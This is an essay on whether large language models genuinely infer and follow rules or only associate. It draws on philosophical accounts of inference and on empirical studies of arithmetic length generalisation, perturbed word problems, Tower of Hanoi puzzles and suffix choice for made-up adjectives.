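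Rounding up would give the opposite result, since the second machine comes much closer to the ideal. Anyone who accepts this theory has to treat the success rate as weak evidence and find out what causes the errors. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count an error as a slip only if it comes from another system that interrupts the first, or from something below the level of thought, such as a blow to the head or a shortage of memory. On their view, a belief can't override a built-in rule. In some language models, knowledge of the world sometimes overrides the handling of syllogisms. Such a model may still have the rule if a separate mechanism interrupts it, but the rule is not built in if the model's belief that the conclusion is false is what stops it. These two cases may be hard to tell apart in a trained network, because nobody designed or labelled its parts.

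The theory also assumes that one can say what a system would do if nothing interfered, an assumption Kripke's sceptic attacked in similar accounts of addition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set his argument aside and accept that some indeterminacy may remain about which rules are built in. They are not sure that having a built-in rule amounts to following one in the fullest sense. But the rule helps explain why the thinker draws the conclusion, so the thinker does more than conform to it.

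Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that inference can involve taking but does not require it. A logician whose theory implies that modus ponens is invalid would still infer "apples are coloured" from "apples are red" and "if apples are red, they are coloured". Unlike most people, though, she would not be willing to think "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this willingness explicit taking. Because she lacks it, she makes the inference without endorsing it.

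### The lioness and the giraffe

The philosopher Cameron Buckner set a lower standard in a 2019 paper on the minimum that inference requires. He wanted an account that covers infants and animals, which have no language and perhaps no thoughts structured like sentences. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) retell his main example in *How LLMs Might Think*. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can kill. But the lions of one reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick. A lioness there treats a giraffe as prey in the riverbed but as dangerous elsewhere. She judges that her present situation resembles earlier ones, which Buckner counts as the lowest grade of inference. He sees no sharp line between inference and association, and treats inference as a refined form of association.

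For a similarity-based reasoner, approximation is the normal method rather than a failure. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to hold a giraffe in place. The lioness can't see the difference, attacks and gets kicked in the head. Her inference was bad, but it came from the same ability as her good ones. By this standard, the machine with thousands of stored links might be reasoning after all if it could adjust to context, for example by not expecting wet ground under a bridge.

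Similarity explains the conclusion about the wet ground well, since most people have often seen wet ground after rain. It explains less well why people readily conclude from "if the dax is blick, the wug is fep" and "the dax is blick" that the wug is fep. Nobody has any experience of daxes, so this argument resembles earlier ones only in its form. A system that can use that resemblance, whatever the words, is already close to having a rule of the kind that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe.

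### Whether thinkers must be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. If it thinks, it must be rational, because thinkers are by nature rational. But if it thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that they would be about statistical patterns in words, since training supplies those. The fact that "wet" often comes after "rained" and "ground" does not imply that any ground is wet. If the model's conclusions were also about words, it might infer correctly, but only about words. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether a model's states can be about the world, which was also Searle's question.

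The first premise is close to Dennett's view that predicting a believer means assuming that it is rational. Dennett used this assumption to count machines as believers, whereas Stoljar and Zhang use it to deny that they think. Gottlieb and colleagues quote them as defending the premise on the grounds that it would be better not to regard a creature as a thinker if it never responded correctly to its evidence. That is plausible, but it concerns only total failure. Stoljar and Zhang define a rational thinker as one that infers correctly in most cases, so a creature that was right a third of the time would count as irrational despite being very different from one that always fails. The defence therefore doesn't apply to systems that merely approximate valid reasoning.

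Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise because an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a fallacy in a pupil's homework still assumes the pupil made an inference. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the main theories all allow for such errors. A person can wrongly take premises to support a conclusion, a fallacious rule could be built into a mind, and the lioness can misjudge the sand. Anything that reasons badly is therefore thinking. This seems correct, and it removes one reason to deny that language models think.

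### A test for mere association

Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their argument rests on how associations and inferences can be changed. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and gets sick, and afterwards the smell makes her feel ill. Learning that the fish contained poison, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't stop this reaction. Extinction (encountering the smell repeatedly without getting sick) or counterconditioning (pairing it with something pleasant) can help. By contrast, someone who infers that a thing is yellow because it is a banana will stop doing so as soon as she learns that bananas are really red and that pranksters have been painting hers yellow.

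The proposed test is that if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another, and reasons cannot, the step is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues apply it to four ways of changing a language model's behaviour:

| Way of changing the model | Example | Verdict of Gottlieb and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More training on text | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" learns from Wikipedia that other words usually follow "sleep" | Extinction |
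| Training on people's ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Adjusting the settings | A higher "temperature" makes the choice of words more random | Too indirect to show anything |
| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

The argument depends mostly on the last verdict, because chatting looks very much like giving reasons. If a user says that it rained, a model will probably reply that the ground outside is wet. If the user adds that a roof covers the ground, the model can withdraw its conclusion after that one sentence, without repeated trials. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that models pick up patterns within a conversation. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model continues with 4 and 9, apparently by working out that y = 2x + 1. They admit that this does not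 look much like associative learning.

They reply that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and the weights do not change during a conversation. So what the user says never becomes one of the model's beliefs and cannot be its reason for anything. They also consider a weaker requirement, that reasons need only redirect the model's attention. But on the account of attention they use, redirected attention is rational only when an inference controls it, and whether models make inferences is what is in dispute.

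No one seems to have published a reply yet, but the step about frozen weights looks vulnerable. Gottlieb and colleagues' own definition of thoughts includes passing judgements as well as standing beliefs. A passing judgement could be in the network's temporary activity, which changes with every word of the conversation, rather than in the weights. People with severe amnesia form almost no lasting new beliefs, yet they can follow an argument and change their minds partway through. Boghossian also counts steps between suppositions as inference, and someone who reasons from a supposition need not believe it.

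The training method is weaker evidence of what a system has learned than the table suggests. A teacher can drill a class in column addition using only ticks and crosses. This resembles conditioning, but some pupils will learn the rule. The logician who rejects modus ponens raises another difficulty, since no argument stops her from drawing the conclusions she disapproves of. By the same test, if years of drilling could break the habit, her modus ponens would have been an association all along. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably deny that drilling could break it, but further training probably could break such a habit in a neural network, because it can change almost anything a network does.

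### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

Others start from what models accomplish. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across subjects, and that once people see that the models don't just repeat their training text, little more argument is needed to show that they infer. Boghossian would say that this skips the main question, since a system could reach new and correct conclusions without taking its premises to support them.

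*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) defends a more qualified claim about models that write out their working before they answer. Such a model learns from worked solutions to imitate a person thinking aloud, and it can also build on what it has written, detect an error and try another route. The paper defines reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argues that behaviour alone can amount to reasoning. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults use many shortcuts whose principles they never grasp.

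A simulated addition produces a real total, whereas a simulated rainstorm, as Searle liked to say, leaves nobody wet. Kempt and Lavie in effect treat reasoning like addition. Their conclusion depends mostly on their definition, however. If solving problems is enough for reasoning, then models that solve problems reason, and the theorists of inference were asking about something else. Kempt and Lavie also concede that models lack understanding and common sense, that their reasoning is brittle, and that one false step can spoil everything after it. Their view that strictly valid deduction is beyond a system that works by probabilities already looks dated, because Claude's agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a computer checked every step.

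Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take the opposite side. They concentrate on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its likely cause, such as supposing that it rained because the lawn is wet. In one example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil and picks the battery as more likely. A mechanic might say the same, but Floridi and colleagues hold that the model has only absorbed how people write explanations. On their account, a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire" rather than inferring a real fire, as people do when they see smoke.

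Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities, gives one standard for weighing explanations. The probability of a hypothesis, given the evidence, is proportional to how likely it was beforehand multiplied by how likely it makes the evidence. Suppose rain falls on 30% of nights, a sprinkler runs on another 10%, and the lawn gets wet on all of those nights and no others. If the lawn is wet, the probability that it rained is 75%. If the pavement beyond the sprinkler's reach is dry, the sprinkler must be the cause. Floridi and colleagues think that models only propose explanations and do not test them against the world unless engineers connect them to something that does. They add that models tend to offer an explanation even when the evidence justifies none.

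One account of the mechanism relies on Shanahan's point that a model answers by predicting likely words. That point doesn't settle how the model works out which words are likely, and one way might be to make the inference from smoke to fire. A historian who reads of smoke in a letter also has only words to go on, so the difference between fire and the word "fire" doesn't separate models from everyone else.

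The failures that Floridi and colleagues cite support their view better. Models from 2023 and 2024 often solved a familiar kind of puzzle but failed when someone changed it slightly, like a student who has memorised the worked examples. This is good evidence that those models were matching patterns. By the same reasoning, success on altered puzzles should count as evidence against pattern matching, and later models have proved theorems for which nobody had written a formal proof to copy. A student who recognises that a new problem resembles an old one may also meet Buckner's minimum for inference, even if she fails on the next problem.

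### Whether a chain of thought could supply the missing step

A model that writes out its working often prints sentences like "It rained, and if it rained the ground is wet; therefore, the ground is wet." Boghossian treats the word "therefore" as a sign of taking, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define explicit taking as a readiness to form a "therefore" thought. So a chain of thought might seem to provide what Boghossian found missing in machines.

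Each word a model prints becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a pupil doing addition uses the small 1 she has written above the next column. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that networks of this type can solve more kinds of problem when they produce intermediate steps than when they must answer immediately. The taking condition requires the reasoner to draw the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it, and a printed line could at least be a cause of what follows.

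But the written steps may not affect the answer through their meaning. Kempt and Lavie also report experiments in which replacing the steps with meaningless filler led to the same results. The model couldn't do the task when it had neither, so the extra text helped mainly by allowing more computation. To find out whether the steps a model prints are the ones that produce its answer, researchers have to examine the network itself.

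Even where the words matter, they can't make the inference for the model, as Carroll's story of the tortoise shows. Suppose the model prints "these premises support the conclusion that the ground is wet" before it prints the conclusion. That sentence corresponds to line C in Achilles' notebook. The model still has to get from A, B and C to Z, and if every such step needed another printed line, it would never reach Z. People are in the same position when they reason on paper. Writing helps them keep track of the premises and lets others criticise each step, but they make the inferences in their heads.

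Buckner is generally optimistic about what neural networks can teach people about human thought, but he regards speculation that language models "in their pure form" are rational as misplaced. In that form, a model only predicts text. Letting it talk to itself gives it a place to store and revise its conclusions, which might bring it closer to a reasoner. Each step would still depend on what the network had learned, which might be a general rule that works for both rain and made-up things like daxes, or only many examples of rain followed by wet ground.

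## Testing for a rule by behaviour

To tell from behaviour alone whether a model has learned a general rule or stored examples, researchers need cases where the two would produce different answers, such as problems that replace "rain" with an invented word like "dax", or sums longer than any in the training data. Models have failed many such tests, and most of the disagreement is about whether something other than the lack of a rule explains the failures.

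### What slips would look like

Suppose a system applies the right rule for addition but gets each digit wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of twenty-digit sums right, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of hundred-digit sums. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this calculation round and asks how long a task a system can complete with a given chance of success, s, if it gets each step right with probability p. The answer is ln s ÷ ln p steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference:

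| Accuracy per digit | 20-digit sums right | 100-digit sums right | Length at which half are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 digits |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 digits |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 digits |

A system that follows the rule but sometimes slips would also score low on long sums, so the way the score falls with length is more informative than a low score alone. If the system gets each digit right 99% of the time, adding ten digits lowers the score by about a tenth of its value, with no sudden drop at any particular length. If a system gets 95% of sums right up to the longest length in its training data and almost none beyond it, slips at a constant rate cannot explain the drop.

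The direction of the errors also matters. Smith, who never carries, always gets a total that is too low, and he gets the same wrong total when he repeats a sum. Random slips would make some totals too high and others too low, and most would disappear on a second attempt. Errors that all go one way suggest a bug or some other rule.

Real performance doesn't fit the formula neatly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that language models' accuracy per step varies over a long task, and that they sometimes correct themselves. People also get tired and lose their place. A pupil who knows the rule for addition might manage three-digit sums in her head but almost never eight-digit ones. So a sudden collapse in accuracy on longer problems is good evidence against a rule only if those problems don't also overload something else, such as memory.

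### The dispute over past tenses

Psychologists and linguists argued about this kind of evidence in the 1980s. David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) trained a small neural network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. They didn't give it the rule "add -ed"; training only adjusted the connections between the sounds of a verb and the sounds of its past tense. They first trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to treat some irregular verbs as regular, much as children who used to say "came" start saying "comed", but it later produced the correct forms again. It also produced the right past tense for many verbs it hadn't been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a mechanism can behave as a rule would predict without any explicit representation of the rule.

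Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) examined the network's mistakes. For "mail", it produced something like "membled", an error that misapplying "add -ed" would not produce. Because the network received only the sounds of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. They also attributed the childlike stage to the sudden increase from ten training verbs to 420, which has no counterpart in children's experience. Pinker and others later defended a mixed theory, in which people form regular past tenses by rule and remember the irregular ones.

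"Membled" seems to be strong evidence that this network did not have the rule. It is much weaker evidence about networks in general, and current language models rarely make such mistakes. But Rumelhart and McClelland's main point still holds despite the criticism. A system that relies on resemblance to familiar verbs will give the same answer for a regular verb as one that applies a rule, so a correct answer does not show which kind of system produced it.

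### New nouns by rule or by analogy

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) therefore examines a less regular part of English, the use of "-ity" or "-ness" to turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Those ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. Hofmann and colleagues made up fifty adjectives with each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and tested which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability. GPT-J is an older open language model whose training text is public.

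Researchers compared GPT-J's choices of suffix with those of two simple programs fitted to the same text. One program infers rules, such as "after -ish, add -ness". The other stores words from the text and chooses a suffix by their similarity to the new word. On "-able" and "-ish", both programs matched GPT-J equally well. On "-ous", the best versions of the similarity and rule programs agreed with GPT-J on 70% and 66% of the words, respectively. On "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

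For the made-up word "pepulative", the rule program adds "-ity", following its rule for words ending in "-tive". The similarity program that takes account of word frequencies chooses "-ness", because "pepulative" looks like "manipulative" and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times but "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "-ness".

The remaining possibility is the mixed theory, that GPT-J might use analogy for the variable endings and a rule for the regular ones. Hofmann and colleagues argued that a rule would treat common and rare words alike. They found that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns even with the most regular endings, and concluded that it handled none of the endings by rule. That conclusion seems hasty. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J had stored many nouns from its training data, but a system can store familiar words and still have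 a rule for new ones. The results on made-up words are better evidence for analogy, though the margins were fairly narrow and count only against one particular rule program.

This study also measured people on the same items. Twenty-two native speakers chose a noun for each made-up adjective, and Hofmann and colleagues took the more popular choice as the human answer:

| Ending | Similarity program | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
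| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -able | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 50% | 40% |

The similarity program in this table matched people better than the rule program did. It counts each known word once, however common the word is, while the version that best matched GPT-J counts every occurrence. This evidence suggests that people, like GPT-J, form these nouns by analogy, but are less influenced by how often they have met a particular word. If the study is taken to show that GPT-J does not follow rules, the same conclusion should apply to English speakers when they turn "-ive" adjectives into nouns.

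### Sums longer than any in training

In arithmetic the right answer isn't a matter of taste, and researchers can control exactly which sums a model has practised. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained several fairly small language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted only if every digit was right. They also tried several ways of helping the models. One fed each number's value into the network alongside the text, and another, the "column labels" in this table, marked which digits belonged in the same column:

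| Model | Longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | None | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number values | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number values | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
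| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number values | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Mistakes at a constant rate cannot explain these results. If Llama-3.2-1B had kept making mistakes at the same rate as on familiar lengths, it would have correctly answered roughly 90% of the sums with one or two extra digits, but it correctly answered one in a thousand.

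The collapse still has two possible causes, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge. The models may lack the rule, or they may be unable to keep track of the digits in an unfamiliarly long number. The column labels help to separate these causes. They contain no information about carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on numbers three or four digits too long from 0% to 34%, so at least part of its trouble was lining up the digits. Bie and colleagues found that this was also a common source of error in much larger models. But the models with labels still failed most of the longest sums, so either alignment was not the only problem or the labels did not fully solve it.

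In a related experiment, small networks learned to read a list of numbers and report whether all of them so far were positive. Training lists had at most forty numbers. Some networks were trained only to give the answer, while others were also trained to write down the running answer after each number. The second group handled longer lists, but they also failed when the lists got long enough. The rule is very simple, so its difficulty probably doesn't explain the failures.

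The results show that a network can score high on inputs of familiar length without having a general method. Because all these networks are small and had narrow training, the results do not show that larger models lack one.

### Changed names, changed numbers and small kiwis

Outsiders seldom know what was in a large commercial model's training data, so they can't be sure which problems are new to it. One solution is to alter a well-known problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in fifty ways and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 language models. A system that applies the right method should give the same answer when only the names change.

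Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. Their scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, by more than 12 percentage points for the model Gemma2-9B. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding conditions, such as a second price cut on a long phone call, lowered the scores more and more steeply. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching the questions to solutions in their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

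The most famous result came from adding a remark that did not affect the correct answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models, such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. Showing a model eight worked solutions to versions of the same question that lacked the remark often did not help.

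Later work has undone much of this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with changed names and numbers on twenty of the original models. A model that finds a question hard will probably fail many of its fifty versions, so the results for those versions are not independent. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those eight cases. With four other wordings of the instructions and worked examples, the effect disappeared entirely in five of the eight.

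A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions for comparison. But this test no longer gives much support to the general claim that language models do much worse when the numbers change. Where larger numbers caused the errors, the models may have chosen the right operations but made arithmetic mistakes.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the effect of irrelevant remarks again, using GPT-4o, which had been in the original study, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released those questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. The three models did about as badly as before. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then checked whether each remark was truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, the remark that a product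 had cost €12 the month before, because a reader might wonder which price to use. On the 117 questions that passed, the remarks lowered the models' scores by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-4o recovered along with the newer models, so the improvement came from the questions and not from two years of progress. One weakness of the check is that a language model may be most likely to call a remark ambiguous when it is the kind that misleads language models. A second checker also often disagreed about which questions to keep. The kiwi question seems clear, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But people usually assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason, so a pupil might wonder why the question brings up the small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variable results from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics,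 but they gave no data on schoolchildren.

### Puzzles that take hundreds of moves

Several of the same researchers tried longer tasks in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer without changing the rules. With n disks, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. The study also used three other puzzles. In one, film actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

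The models were reasoning models of early 2025. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote out less of their working, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the complete solution method in the prompt made no difference.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen replied that the experiments were at fault, not the models. The full list of moves for a large stack can be longer than the longest answer a model can give, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long list. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the moves for fifteen disks. They nearly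 always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. In his version of the slip calculation, a model that gets each small piece of text right 99.9% of the time will produce a faultless answer of 10,000 pieces less than once in 20,000 attempts.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues conceded the point about the river puzzle and dropped the impossible cases, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves. They also rejected the explanation that the solutions were too long for the models to write out. With eight disks, the models usually made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of room. Randomness in how a model chooses its words was not the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier, with that randomness switched off.

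If a model slips at a constant rate, a first error at around move 40 suggests a rate of about one in forty. A model with that rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, did so nearly every time. It also once got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So it made more errors per move as the stack grew, which a constant slip rate does not explain. A growing burden on memory might, since a taller stack gives the solver more to keep track of at every move.

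Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer would not be a problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. On solvable river puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, but it had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

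It seems these models could state the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out for long. Whether that counts against their having the rule depends on what we expect of people. Someone who knows the method but slips on average once in 500 moves would finish ten disks without an error only about 13% of the time. None of these three papers reports how well people dictate the moves without a board in front of them.

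Newer systems do much better on comparable tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models with added error correction, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of completing it without an error, a system would need to make less than one error in about 1.5 million moves. As with the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the reliability is a property of the whole system, not of the models in it.

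*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a single model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, succeeds at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Its written working grows in proportion to the length of the plan. In summaries of that working, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs, then removes them in order. This is how someone applying a method would proceed, unlike the shrinking effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw in 2025.

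Solving a famous puzzle is weaker evidence than solving an unfamiliar version of it, because the standard moves may be in the training text. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a Tower of Hanoi with scrambled disk labels, so that disk 7 is the second smallest and disk 5 the largest. The prompt explains how to work out each move. A model that had memorised the usual list of moves would name the wrong disks, while one that applied the method would only have to translate the labels. Addition can be tested in a similar way by switching to base nine, where 27 + 35 makes 63. Someone who understands carrying can do this sum by carrying at nine instead of ten.

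### Stating a rule and then applying it

Teachers judge pupils by their method as well as their answers. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that a child who shows the right method can pass despite a few errors, because the method works for numbers of any length. The essay questions whether this applies to language models, because their written working is just more output and may not be how they reached the answer.

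Barman and colleagues tested the idea on 214 pairs of word problems. The problems in each pair have the same structure but different stories and numbers. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first had to write the general formula for the egg problem, (a − b − c) × d. It then received its own formula and had to use it to find the laboratory's revenue, $3,485. In a separate test, the model solved the laboratory problem directly.

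Barman and colleagues tested ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, switching off extended reasoning in those that had it. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problem directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a considerable difference that the direct scores had not shown.

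With numbers of up to thirteen digits, the models could still write the formulas but often could not use them:

| Model | Right answer from own formula, ordinary numbers | Right answer from own formula, 13-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.3% | 2.3% |

Llama-3.1-70B wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time in both conditions. Barman and colleagues take the decline as a failure to follow the rule. A more charitable reading is that the model could identify the right calculation but not carry it out. One of their own checks supports this reading. When Qwen3-32B received the large numbers already matched to their letters but no formula, it scored 45.3%, almost the same as with its formula, so the large numbers were the obstacle either way.

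Other tests gave the model the rule. Each of 500 geometry questions stated a criterion, such as one for whether three points lie on a line, and asked for the working followed by yes or no. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80% correctly and gave sound working for 69%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57% correctly, not much better than guessing, and gave sound working for only 18%. So OLMo reached more than two thirds of its right answers without validly applying the rule in the prompt.

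The most revealing test used addition. The prompt described the school method as a repeated procedure in which the model takes the last digit of each number, adds them with any carry, writes down the new digit, removes the last digits and starts again. The model had to record every stage and then give the total. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. If it had applied the procedure with a constant error rate per digit, its expected accuracy at 35 digits would have been 0.9⁷, or 48%. Judged by its answers alone, the model looks roughly as if it follows the rule but makes occasional mistakes, perhaps slightly more often as the work goes on.

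The recorded stages are evidence against this. Of the 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with correct working. Across all lengths, the model's carries were right about half the time, no better than if it had always written the same digit. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a zero for every digit of the total, which would have led to 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it must have found the total some other way. Even so, writing out the faulty working seems to have helped. On 35-digit sums, the model did better with it than when it gave only the answer (26%) or used its own step-by-step method (14%).

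This result shows that the model was not following the procedure in the prompt, though it may still have been following another procedure for addition. A smooth decline in accuracy is weak evidence that a model is following a particular rule, because the decline here fitted the supplied rule fairly well even though the model was hardly using it.

### Whether success could ever prove a rule

Barman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Kripke's argument about quaddition. In their view, testing a model on new cases only adds to a finite record that still fits many rules, so success never establishes that the model has acquired the rule, however far those cases are from its training. They add that a person at least belongs to a community that keeps correcting her, whereas a model in a test is checked against a fixed list of answers.

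This is logically correct, but it applies to every test, including theirs. They recommend testing whether a model can form a general formula and whether it can apply a procedure repeatedly to its own results. A model that passed all their tests would have produced another finite list of successes, and the sceptic could invent a rule that fits those too. They may be right that a model needs both abilities to extend a rule reliably, but behaviour alone could not prove that it had them. Behaviour alone could not prove that children have them either, yet everyone accepts children's exams.

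Tests can still exclude particular alternatives, as they do for most scientific hypotheses. Success with made-up words excludes mere recall of the answers, and success with longer numbers excludes any rule that changes at the edge of the training data. The rules that remain after a wide range of tests tend to be either the intended one or strange ones like quaddition with a very high limit. Nobody seriously suspects a person of following such a strange rule without some special reason. With a trained network there is sometimes a reason, since Llama-3.2-1B in effect had a rule that stopped working at sixteen digits.

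Failure is easier to interpret when its pattern is specific. "Membled" and a sharp drop in accuracy one digit beyond the training data are both strong evidence that a network isn't following the ordinary rule, unless someone can identify another limitation that would produce them. A gradual decline in accuracy, or trouble with thirteen-digit multiplication, is very weak evidence against it. If two procedures would give the same answers and the same mistakes, testing more sums won't show which one the network uses. Someone would have to examine how it computes its answers.

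## Testing for a rule by looking inside the network

Two systems can give the same answers and make the same mistakes but work quite differently inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. If the programmers chose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, nobody could tell the machine from her during that hour. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark it made.

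Block considered the objection that he was just redefining intelligence, and replied with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. People stop calling Jones a genius once they find this out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument doesn't apply to arithmetic. A program that looks up totals in a stored table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 gives the same answers for those pairs as a perfect adder, so only its inner workings could show that it isn't adding.

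A table of all sums of forty-digit numbers would be too large to store, so a network that correctly adds long random numbers can't be relying on a complete table. But it could combine partial tables with estimates and shortcuts, and its answers might not reveal this.

### A network that adds with angles

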